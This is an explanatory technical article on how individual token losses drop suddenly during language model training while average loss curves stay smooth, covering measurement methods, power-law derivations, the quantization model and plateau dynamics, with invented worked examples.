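# Sudden per-token loss drops hidden inside smooth language model training curves

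## What is a per-token loss curve, and when does a drop in it count as sudden?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the text in that batch slightly more probable. Each adjustment is a training step, and a long run can take a million of them. Developers usually track progress with the average loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts across many words. It tends to fall smoothly, fast at first and then increasingly slowly.

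The loss on one word in one sentence can stay level for much of a training run and then fall within a short stretch. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) found sudden falls and rises in the loss on individual words while the loss over the whole corpus fell smoothly. Sudden drops interest researchers because they may mark when a model picks up a specific ability, and because the average loss often shows little sign of them.

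### From probabilities to loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand" as three separate tokens. Most current models do next-token prediction: given the text up to some point, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which might have 50,000 entries. Multiply together the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and the product is the probability of the whole text. Taking the logarithm turns that unwieldy product into a sum with one term for each token, and flipping the sign makes every term positive or zero. That term is the per-token loss:

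loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits instead. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 10.82 | 15.61 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
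| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A token's loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model assigns to it, so a model that starts by assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss near 10.8 nats. The change in loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Raising the correct token's probability from 1% to 10% lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, while raising it from 50% to 90% lowers it by only 0.6.

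The aggregate loss is the mean of the per-token losses over a batch or an evaluation text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a typical series for a 160-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of models with published copies saved throughout training. On a fixed sample of text, the mean loss was 3.734 at step 1,000, then 3.140, 2.964, 2.801 and 2.677 at steps 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on one task, a forced choice between two answers, fell below chance and then recovered, but this change is not visible in the five averages.

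In masked prediction, the model instead receives a passage with some tokens blanked out and estimates each missing token from the words on both sides. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained such models with 15% of the tokens blanked. The loss is again −ln p, but it is computed only on the blanked tokens. To score a whole sentence, they blank one token at a time and add up the log-probabilities. By this measure, "These patients do respect themselves" should score higher than the same sentence ending in "himself".

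Both kinds of model usually contain attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head gives a weight to every other position it can access. It then passes along information from those positions in proportion to their weights, so a prediction at one position can draw on words elsewhere in the text. The best-known abrupt changes in training involve induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text, and heads that specialise in grammatical relations.

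### How to record a loss trajectory

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. A researcher runs every checkpoint on the same evaluation text, preferably one that the model did not train on, and stores the loss at each position instead of averaging. Each loss is for a token in context, meaning one token at one place in the text, together with everything the model has available when predicting it. The same word two lines further down is a different token in context. The losses for one token in context at successive checkpoints, in order, make up its loss trajectory. Since the text never changes, any change in the trajectory comes from the weights.

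Chang and colleagues trained five models of 124 million weights that differed only in their seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, and saved 222 checkpoints of each. They then tracked the loss, in bits, on ten tokens from each of 100,000 passages held back from training, which gave a million curves per model. They present one of these curves as an example of "forgetting", in which the loss rises again for a time. It tracks the token "lane" after a passage about software called fastlane that breaks off at "fast". Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested more than 1,400 checkpoints from different models on about 110,000 tokens of English.

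The table below shows the loss, in nats, on "of", the second "Marsh", and "Leeds" in the sentence "At the end of the day Dr Marsh locked the clinic, and a patient who had missed Dr Marsh drove home to Leeds." Both the sentence and the losses are invented. The model has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the table omits most of the checkpoints where little changes.

| Step | "of" | second "Marsh" | "Leeds" | Mean of the three |
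|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 5.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 5.03 |
| 19,000 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.00 |
| 21,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 3.03 |
| 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 2.90 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 2.80 |

All three losses fall at the start, because a model first learns which tokens are common. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, 99.8% of the tokens that the models produced at step 100 were "the", a comma or a full stop. The losses then diverge. "At the end of" is a stock phrase, so the model soon predicts "of" well. To predict the second "Marsh", the model must look back to the earlier "Dr" and reuse the name that followed it, which it learns to do between steps 20,000 and 21,000. Nothing in the sentence makes Leeds more likely than any other town, so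 the loss on "Leeds" never falls far below the level that word frequency alone would give.

The late drop is easy to see in a mean over three tokens, but in a text of a million tokens, the same fall of 5.8 nats on "Marsh" would lower the mean by 0.0000058 nats.

Real trajectories can look like the "Marsh" column. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) describes a Pythia model with 410 million weights that had to complete a repeated string of numbers. For most of training, the probability it gave to the correct token stayed near zero. Then, in a very short interval, it rose to about 0.6, which is a loss of about 0.5 nats. A plot of probability can make the earlier part of training look flatter than it is, though, because a rise from 0.001% to 1% is barely visible but lowers the loss by 6.9 nats.

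### How narrow the fall is

Papers call these events breakthroughs, phase changes or phase transitions, mostly without distinguishing between the terms. Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they require the change to become sharp in an appropriate limit, so a steep curve is not enough. For a neural network, that might mean the change gets sharper as the network gets wider or the amount of data grows. Few single training curves could show this, so we need a less strict criterion.

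One possible measure of how sudden a drop is is its 10–90% width. This is the amount of training between the points where the loss has completed 10% and 90% of its fall from the level before the drop to the level after it. Excluding the first and last 10% of the fall keeps slow drift on either side from inflating the width.

The width is easy to compute once a smooth curve stands in for the noisy data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fit each trajectory with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs from a high plateau to a low one:

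loss(t) ≈ low plateau + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The learning time τ is the centre of the drop, and λ sets how steep it is. For this curve, the 10–90% interval, which Wang and colleagues shade on their example plots, has a width of 2 ln 9 / λ, or about 4.4/λ. Their median λ of 0.313 would imply a width of about 14 units of training, but they do not state the unit, so we cannot tell from this how sudden the typical drop is.

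A drop's suddenness can be measured by dividing its width by the learning time, which compares the width with the training that has already elapsed. A fall that takes 1,000 steps is slow at step 1,000 but abrupt at step 100,000. In the invented table, "Marsh" passes both the 10% and the 90% mark between two neighbouring checkpoints, so its width is less than 1,000 steps, under 5% of the roughly 20,500 steps elapsed. For "of", interpolating between checkpoints gives a width of about 1,700 steps around a centre near step 700, a ratio of about 2.5. Its loss fell gradually, with no flat stretch beforehand, although the drop looks sudden when all 30,000 steps are plotted on a linear axis.

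Dividing by the length of the whole run would blur this difference, putting "of" at about 6% and "Marsh" at no more than 3%, and almost any early drop would count as sudden. Dividing by elapsed training also accounts for the flat stretch before the drop, because the ratio can be small only if the loss spent most of the run so far without completing a tenth of its fall. The cutoff between sudden and gradual is still a judgement.

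Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely anyone can measure a drop's duration, since a drop between two neighbouring checkpoints could have taken the whole gap or a single step. Chang and colleagues increased the gap in proportion to the step count, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at step one million. For most of the run, the gap is therefore about 2.5% of the elapsed training, which suits a measure of a drop's width relative to elapsed training.

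### Where the curve bends

Chen and colleagues use a formula that locates a change instead of measuring its width. For a measured quantity f, a point in training t and a fixed distance D, the break point is the t that maximises

[f(t + D) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − D)]

The left bracket is the change in f over the next interval of length D, and the right bracket is the change over the previous one. Their difference is large where f starts increasing much faster than before, so the formula approximates the point of greatest acceleration.

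The acceleration formula, as printed, is largest at the start of a sudden rise but near the end of a sudden drop, so finding the start of a drop in loss requires a minus sign in front of f. "Marsh" with D = 1,000 shows the difference. If f is the probability of the correct token, it is about 0.001 at steps 19,000 and 20,000, 0.33 at step 21,000 and 0.50 at step 22,000. The expression equals 0.33 at step 20,000 and −0.17 at step 21,000, so its maximum is at step 20,000, where the improvement begins. If f is the loss, the expression is (1.1 − 6.9) − (6.9 − 7.0) = −5.7 at step 20,000 and (0.7 − 1.1) − (1.1 − 6.9) = 5.4 at step 21,000, so its maximum is at step 21,000, where the improvement is nearly over.

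Chen and colleagues describe the break as the "sharpest angle" in the curve, which would cover bends in either direction, but the printed formula is signed, so it picks out bends in only one direction. They apply it to two scores that rise during training, one for how closely attention follows grammatical relations and one for accuracy on a grammar test, so the breaks they call onsets do mark where the rises start. They also refer to a break in the loss curve of some of their models without mentioning a change of sign.

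*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) gives the same formula and says it computes the "start" of a breakthrough. The paper applies it to the loss on single examples and to components of that loss, which fall as the model improves, but doesn't mention flipping the sign. Unless the code does so, the formula finds the end of each drop instead of the start. The paper counts a breakthrough as hidden when its average time for a group of examples comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened, which happens at step 1,000 in the arithmetic experiment. In that case, if the times are ends, a drop that began at step 900 and finished at step 1,100 would count as hidden.

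Even with the sign right, the formula cannot show that a change was sudden, because some t always maximises it, however gentle the curve. The t it picks also depends on D, which Kangaslahti and colleagues set to 100 steps and Chen and colleagues set to 5,000 in an example. If D is 1,000, the formula returns step 1,000 for the loss in the last column of the invented table. That is where the initial plunge levels off, so the formula misses the "Marsh" drop. It is useful for dating a change once the width has shown that the change was abrupt.

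These measures let researchers ask whether a smooth average loss reflects smooth learning or consists largely of sudden drops that happen at different times. Two studies that started from a smoothly falling average give different pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement on a typical token is concentrated in one localised fall. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, which follows individual tokens through the training of the OLMo-2 language model, describes noisy trajectories with no obvious common shape, a substantial fraction of which fit a power law, a curve that flattens gradually without a step.

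## How can many sudden drops add up to a smooth curve?

The average loss over many tokens is smooth if the losses on individual tokens drop at different times and no single drop makes up much of the total. Tokens that all improve gradually can produce the same average. This is how Wang and colleagues and the study of OLMo-2 could reach different conclusions about per-token losses despite similar-looking average curves.

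### Adding up sudden drops

Suppose that every token's loss drops instantly by the same amount d, and that tokens differ only in when they drop. Ignore whatever loss remains afterwards, since it only adds a constant. Let the drop times s start at 1 and have density a·s^−(1+a), so that early drops are common and late ones increasingly rare. At time t, only the tokens that have yet to drop still contribute:

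L(t) = d × ∫ₜ^∞ a·s^−(1+a) ds = d·t^−a

This is a power law, meaning that multiplying the training time by a fixed factor divides the loss by a fixed factor. With a = 0.5, doubling the training time divides the loss by about 1.41. The loss on each individual token instead stays flat, drops suddenly, then stays flat again.

The table below uses invented data and models each drop as a sigmoid, because real drops take some time. Each token's loss falls by 6 nats, and the 10–90% width of the drop is a fifth of the token's learning time. The learning times follow the density above with a = 0.5, starting at step 1,000. The second column averages four tokens, with learning times near steps 1,300, 2,600, 7,100 and 64,000. The third averages 10,000 tokens. The last column is for 10,000 tokens that improve gradually, which the next part explains.

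| Step | 4 sudden tokens | 10,000 sudden tokens | 10,000 gradual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.99 | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| 2,000 | 4.49 | 4.24 | 3.59 |
| 4,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| 8,000 | 1.59 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| 16,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 32,000 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 64,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 128,000 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

With four tokens, the average loss is a staircase. It barely moves between steps 8,000 and 32,000, then falls to zero when the last token's loss drops. With 10,000 tokens, the individual drops are no longer visible, and from step 2,000 onwards the average stays within about 0.1% of a power law.

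Neighbouring drops blur together when the gap between them is smaller than their width. If R tokens have yet to drop, the gap to the next drop is about 1/(aR) of the time elapsed. With a = 0.5 and a width of 0.2, the gap reaches the width when R is about 10, so the average stays smooth until only about ten tokens are left. If tokens drop in groups because they depend on the same ability, R is the number of groups left to drop. The average over a million tokens could therefore have visible steps if those tokens depended on only a few abilities.

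Wang and colleagues express the same sum in terms of the slope of the aggregate loss. Take the rate at which a typical token's loss falls, and plot it against time measured from that token's learning time. The result is a single hump, which they call a learning pulse, and I'll write it as g. The area under it is the size of the drop. If p(τ) is the density of learning times, then

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ

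This operation, called a convolution, puts a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds the copies together. The pulse blurs the distribution of learning times, so features of p much narrower than the pulse disappear and broader ones remain. If the pulse is narrow compared with the scale on which p changes, the slope of the aggregate loss follows the density of learning times, multiplied by the size of the drop. A power-law density then reproduces the result of the first derivation. An even spread of learning times gives a straight line, and a cluster of them gives a visible bump.

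The formula requires every token to have the same pulse, including the same width. In the table above, later drops are wider, so the formula applies there only if training time is on a logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues report that learning times in real text roughly follow a power law, but the derivation does not depend on this.

### The same curve from gradual learning

Now suppose that no token ever drops suddenly. The loss on each one decays as d·e^(−rt), which is steepest at the very start and has no plateau before the fall. The tokens differ only in their rate r, which lies between 0 and 1 and has density a·r^(a−1). For large t, the average is

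L(t) = d × ∫₀¹ a·r^(a−1)·e^(−rt) dr ≈ d·Γ(1 + a)·t^−a

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. This is again a power law with exponent a. In the last column of the table, each doubling from step 4,000 onwards divides the loss by about 1.41, just as it does for the sudden tokens. The two columns differ by a constant factor of about 0.89, which is Γ(1.5).

The two results match because both populations have the same mix of fast and slow tokens. A token whose loss decays at rate r has a characteristic time s = 1/r, and converting the density of rates into a density of times gives a·s^−(1+a), the density from the first derivation. More generally, if all tokens follow one curve stretched to different timescales, the spread of timescales sets the exponent. The shape of the curve affects only the constant in front, provided that each curve eventually falls faster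 than t^−a. So a smooth power law in the aggregate loss is not evidence for either sudden or gradual learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied a simple model that does learn gradually. It is linear and predicts the next word from the current word alone. They trained it on squared error instead of log loss, so its progress can be calculated exactly. With ordinary gradient descent, the error in predicting what follows a given word shrinks by a constant factor at every step, without a plateau. The factor depends on how common the word is. If the frequency of the kth most common word is proportional to k^−(1+α), with α above zero, the total excess error falls with the number of steps t as t^(−α/(1+α)).

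Real word frequencies are closer to α = 0, the pattern known as Zipf's law, where the power law no longer holds. Instead, the share of the error removed grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, and a larger vocabulary requires more steps.

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago when averaging learning curves over people or animals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by the psychologist William Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average curve looks gradual. *Slow or sudden* describes the same problem with averages over laboratory animals, which hide how quickly many of them go from naive to expert.

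Averaging can also mislead about gradual changes. In an experiment on the sense of balance, *On the time course of short-term forgetting* found that a power function's error in describing how individuals forget was on average 31% greater than an exponential's. When all 921 measurements were fitted together, the difference was negligible. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* found that a single power law fitted the average practice curves on four mental tasks almost perfectly, while the individual curves were better described by several separate pieces. Both studies avoided the problem by looking at individuals, and the equivalent for a language model is to record each token's loss trajectory.

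### The quantization model

The best-known theory built on sudden learning comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls as a power law when models, datasets and training runs grow, even though some abilities seem to appear all at once. They propose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. An example is knowing how to continue a numbered sequence. The theory has three hypotheses:

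1. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions call on the quanta follow a power law.

To derive the loss, rank the quanta by how often text calls for them, and let the share of tokens that need the kth be

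p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, so that the shares add up to 1. Assume that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning it lowers the token's loss from B to A. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the mean loss

L_n = A·Σ_{k≤n} p_k + B·Σ_{k>n} p_k = A + (B − A)·Σ_{k>n} p_k

Replacing the last sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ A + (B − A) / (α·ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

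So the loss above the floor A falls as a power of the number of quanta learned. Getting from there to training steps takes one more assumption, that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the first takes T steps, the kth takes T·k^(α+1). After S steps the model has learned n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and

L − A ∝ S^−α/(α+1)

This is the same as the first derivation, with a = α/(α+1). The power law in frequencies has become a power law in learning times. Kunstner and Bach obtain the same exponent from the same frequencies with purely gradual learning. Both accounts assume that rarer things take proportionally longer to learn, which is enough to determine the exponent.

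Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on to identify the subtask, followed by 100 task bits. For each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular task bits is odd or even. The three bits differ between subtasks, and the network has to learn which ones to use. The subtask frequencies followed the power law above with α = 0.4.

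In one experiment, small networks with a single hidden layer were trained for 200,000 steps. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for the more common subtasks, while the mean loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that many sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve when the data have the right structure.

The theory predicts an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues point out that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time proportional to frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. But putting 0.81 into the derivation only raises the prediction to 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4), or about 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. Some of the rest is probably due to the finite number of subtasks. A power law continues only if there are always rarer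 subtasks to learn, and with only 500, the model runs out of new ones to learn, which makes the end of the curve steeper.

The quantization model also assumes that quanta do not interfere with each other. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a related result without this assumption. They studied a network trained on random inputs, with squared error loss, to fit a sum of many separate functions. Its neurons can in principle compete for the same function, but the proof shows that the network learns the functions almost independently.

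If the pth function has size proportional to p^(−β), with β above 1/2, the network learns it in a sharp transition at a time proportional to p^β. The total loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. With β = 1, for example, the network learns the pth function at a time proportional to p, which lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/p², so the remaining loss falls as 1/t. This power law requires many functions whose sizes span a wide range. If the sizes differed only by a constant factor, the transitions would be too close together to produce it.

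Whether language works like this is less clear. On Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss falls as model size grows, with an exponent of 0.083. If that is α, the exponent for training steps should be about 0.077, but they measured between 0.037 and 0.06. They also concede that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply than assuming that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that they depend on several quanta.

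### Does the power law come from the data?

If the shape of the average loss curve depends on when each token's loss drops, then changing the mix of easy and hard examples should change the shape. Wang and colleagues tested this with modular arithmetic. Each example is an expression built from additions, subtractions and multiplications, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the result by 23. Longer expressions are harder, and the lengths ran from 1 to 10. They computed the loss only on the final answer, so a model guessing evenly among the 23 possible answers would have a loss of ln 23, or about 3.1 nats.

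They first trained a small transformer, the usual architecture for language models, for 400,000 steps on data in which all ten lengths were equally common. Losses on individual answers stayed near the guessing level, then dropped towards zero within a limited interval. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last. The mean loss did not follow a power law but fell in a nearly straight line, as the convolution formula gives when learning times are evenly spread.

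Wang and colleagues also trained and evaluated a model on a second dataset, in which the frequency of each length was roughly proportional to 1/length², so about 65% of the examples had length 1 and fewer than 1% had length 10. The model still learned from easy to hard, the drops remained localised, and a single average pulse combined with the learning times still reproduced the rate at which the mean loss fell. But they do not report fitting a power law to the mean loss in this run. The experiment therefore shows that data without a power law can produce an average without one, but not that adding the power law to the data restores it in the average.

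The close reconstructions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the pulse and the learning times come from fits to the same curves whose average they reproduce. In a second, more informative experiment on the same task, Wang and colleagues resumed training from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, and shifted ten percentage points of the sampling probability from examples the model had learned early to examples it was due to learn soon after the restart. Training reached its target 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times sooner, respectively. Learning times moved earlier, while the height of the pulses barely changed. So at least on this task, the timing of the drops can be changed deliberately, and the average curve shifts with it.

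A power law can also arise without one in the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive it from the last stage of a language model, where a function called softmax converts a score for each token into a probability. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model has to spread the scores far apart. Call the spread β. In a one-layer model trained on random inputs, once β is fairly large but still well short of its target, the loss is proportional to 1/β and its slope to 1/β². Since training follows the slope,

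dβ/dt ∝ β^−2, so β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

The exponent does not depend on how common different skills are. It still reflects a mixture of timescales, but here the mixture comes from the softmax, because inputs where the two best candidates nearly tie take the longest to settle. Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on Pythia and OLMo models. Later in training, the Pythia exponents were very close to 1/3, and OLMo behaved similarly.

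This result differs from the exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 that Michaud and colleagues measured, even though both used Pythia. Much of the difference probably comes from the fitting. Liu and colleagues subtract a constant for the part of the loss that more training would not remove, and they measure time by the total size of the training steps rather than their number. The fitted exponent is very sensitive to that constant, so an approximate match to a theory's exponent is weak support for the theory.

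Other properties of a network might also determine the exponent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied a simplified network that has to fit many features into a limited space. They found an exponent of about 1 regardless of the data's statistics. Without the space constraint, the exponent depended on the data.

### When a drop shows in the average

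A drop shows in the aggregate loss if it affects enough tokens, by enough, at about the same time. The size of the change is the share of tokens affected times their average drop:

change in aggregate loss = share of tokens × size of their drop

If 2% of the tokens in a text each drop by 1.5 nats, the mean falls by 0.03 nats. Whether anyone would notice depends on how fast the mean was already falling. In the 160-million-weight Pythia model, it fell by about 0.025 nats per 1,000 steps between steps 5,000 and 10,000. If all the affected tokens dropped within the same 1,000 steps, the mean would fall more than twice as fast, and the curve would have a visible bump. If the drops were spread evenly over the 5,000 steps, they would add only 0.006 nats per 1,000 steps to the decline, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in slope. If only one token in 10,000 dropped, the mean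 would fall by 0.00015 nats, too little to see even if the drops happened all at once.

Most abilities that matter for only a few tokens will therefore not be visible in the average loss curve. But induction heads and syntactic attention, the two best-studied cases, are partly visible because each affects enough tokens over a short enough stretch of training.

So far, every token has either improved or stayed the same. In practice many get worse, and their losses cancel some of the gains. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this cancellation in models of 14 to 472 million weights. If Δℓ is the change in one token's loss between two checkpoints, they define

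M = mean of |Δℓ|

D = 1 − |sum of Δℓ| / sum of |Δℓ|

M is how much the loss on a typical token changes in either direction. D is the fraction of that movement that cancels out, from 0 if all tokens move the same way to 1 if gains and losses balance exactly. It follows that the change in the aggregate loss is

|ΔL| = M × (1 − D)

For example, if loss falls by 0.5 nats on 55% of tokens and rises by 0.5 nats on the other 45%, then M is 0.5 and D is 0.9. The mean loss falls by only 0.05 nats, a tenth of the change on each token.

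Mircea and colleagues studied why the aggregate loss starts to fall much more slowly early in training, at around step 5,000 in their models. They compared each checkpoint with one at twice the step count, measuring the average size of the change in per-token loss (M) and the fraction of that change that cancels out across tokens (D). During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it ten times slower. After the slowdown, the average token's loss still changed by about 0.5 with each doubling of training, but the mean loss moved by only about 0.025. The researchers call this zero-sum learning and attribute it to tokens pulling the weights in opposite directions, so that an update that helps some tokens harms others.

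Some of this movement is probably noise from losses that fluctuate back and forth, since the measured cancellation shrinks as the interval between checkpoints gets longer. But lasting trade-offs would hide drops that should be visible under the share-times-size rule. For example, if the loss falls by 1.5 nats on 2% of tokens and rises by 1 nat on another 3%, the mean does not change.

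## Why does the loss on a token fall suddenly instead of gradually?

The loss on a token probably falls suddenly because predicting it takes two or more parts of the network that are of little use without each other. While these parts are all weak, strengthening any one of them barely lowers the loss, so training changes them slowly and the loss plateaus. As they grow stronger, each makes the others more useful, and the loss falls quickly. In transformers, one of the parts is often an attention pattern, and in several experiments the plateau disappeared when researchers supplied the right pattern.

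### Two factors that are useful only together

The simplest model with a plateau and a drop has two adjustable numbers, a and b, whose product should equal 1. Its loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Here a could be how strongly one layer passes on a useful signal, and b how strongly the next layer responds to it. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how much a small increase in it would lower the loss. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, this gives

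da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The speed at which a changes depends on b, and the reverse, so if both start near zero, neither moves much. Suppose that they start equal, and write u for their product. Then

du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u) = 2u(1 − u)

While u is small, it grows exponentially. Going from 0.00001 to 0.0001 takes about as long as going from 0.01 to 0.1, but does almost nothing for the loss. As u approaches 1, the factor 1 − u slows the growth to a halt. The full solution is a sigmoid:

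u(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − u₀)/u₀)·e^(−2t))

where u₀ is the starting value. The midpoint, u = ½, comes at t = ½ ln((1 − u₀)/u₀). That is 3.45 if u starts at 0.001, and 6.91 if it starts at 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ln 9, or about 2.2, in both cases. A weaker start lengthens the wait and not the fall.

The table shows the loss for both starting values. For comparison, the second column shows the loss for a single factor that starts at zero, with L = ½(1 − a)².

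| Time | One factor | Two factors, u₀ = 0.001 | Two factors, u₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.254 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.479 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.370 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The theory comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). The paper studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs. With uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, each pattern that links inputs to outputs follows the equation for u independently of the others. The time to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength in the data. A network with a nonlinear step between its layers behaved similarly in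 their simulations, although they caution that this probably depends on the problem.

A single-layer linear network can compute anything that a deeper one can, but the two learn differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compared them on data about living things and their properties. The single-layer network approached the answer exponentially, fastest at the start, and learned all distinctions at about the same time. The deeper network learned each distinction along a sigmoid curve, and learned broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Since both networks can represent the same solution, the plateaus in the sigmoid curves must come from the layered structure.

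The plateau also requires both factors to start small. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, then b grows at full speed from the start. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a² + b² never falls below 1, and u rises at least as fast as a single factor would.

These drops are not very sudden by the measure used earlier, width divided by learning time. The ratios for u are 0.64 and 0.32. To get the ratio down to 0.05, u would have to start near 10⁻³⁸, so two equal factors cannot plausibly explain the sharpest drops. Adding a third factor makes the drop much sharper. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)² and all three factors start at 0.01, the product u = abc again starts at 0.000001, but it now follows du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(1 − u). It reaches its midpoint at about t = 99 with a width of about 2.0, which gives a ratio of 0.02. Abilities that need several parts to work together could therefore have much sharper drops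 than the two-factor model suggests.

### Attention as one of the factors

An attention head can only help with a prediction if it attends to the right position and later weights use the information it retrieves. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) built a task with just these two requirements in *The emergence of sparse attention*. The model receives T random vectors, each with d entries, and has to output a fixed linear transformation of the last one. It must learn both the transformation and that only the last vector matters.

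Attention starts out spread evenly. With 512 vectors, the relevant one gets about 0.2% of the weight, so the signal for learning the transformation is very weak. Attention initially gets no signal, because putting more weight on the relevant vector doesn't lower the loss until the model has learned some of the transformation. The transformation therefore starts to improve first. Extra weight on the relevant vector then lowers the loss, so attention shifts toward it. This strengthens the signal for the transformation, and each improvement speeds up the other. Under some simplifying assumptions, the process reduces to two variables, and Zucchet and colleagues compare the feedback between them to that in deep linear networks.

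In this simplified model, the plateau's length was almost exactly proportional to T and to the square root of d. Repeating the relevant vector B times within the input shortened the plateau by a factor of about B. In ordinary two-layer transformers, the plateau also lengthened with T and d, but in proportion to T to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found something similar in a task that requires copying. The model sees N labelled items and then one of them again without its label, which it has to supply. They describe attention with two numbers. One, β, sets how strongly attention favours the matching item, and the other, w, sets how much the label found there affects the answer. Early in training,

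dw/dt ∝ (e^β − cw)/N and dβ/dt ∝ w·e^β/N

where c is between 0 and 1. The softmax inside the attention layer turns β into e^β, so the feedback accelerates faster than in the ab model, which may be another reason why real drops are sharper. If w starts at zero and β at a small value β₀, the wait is approximately N√(2π)·e^(−β₀). Their small transformers confirmed that the median wait grows linearly with N. The exponential dependence on β₀ also helps explain why runs that differ only in seed can have the same drop at very different times.

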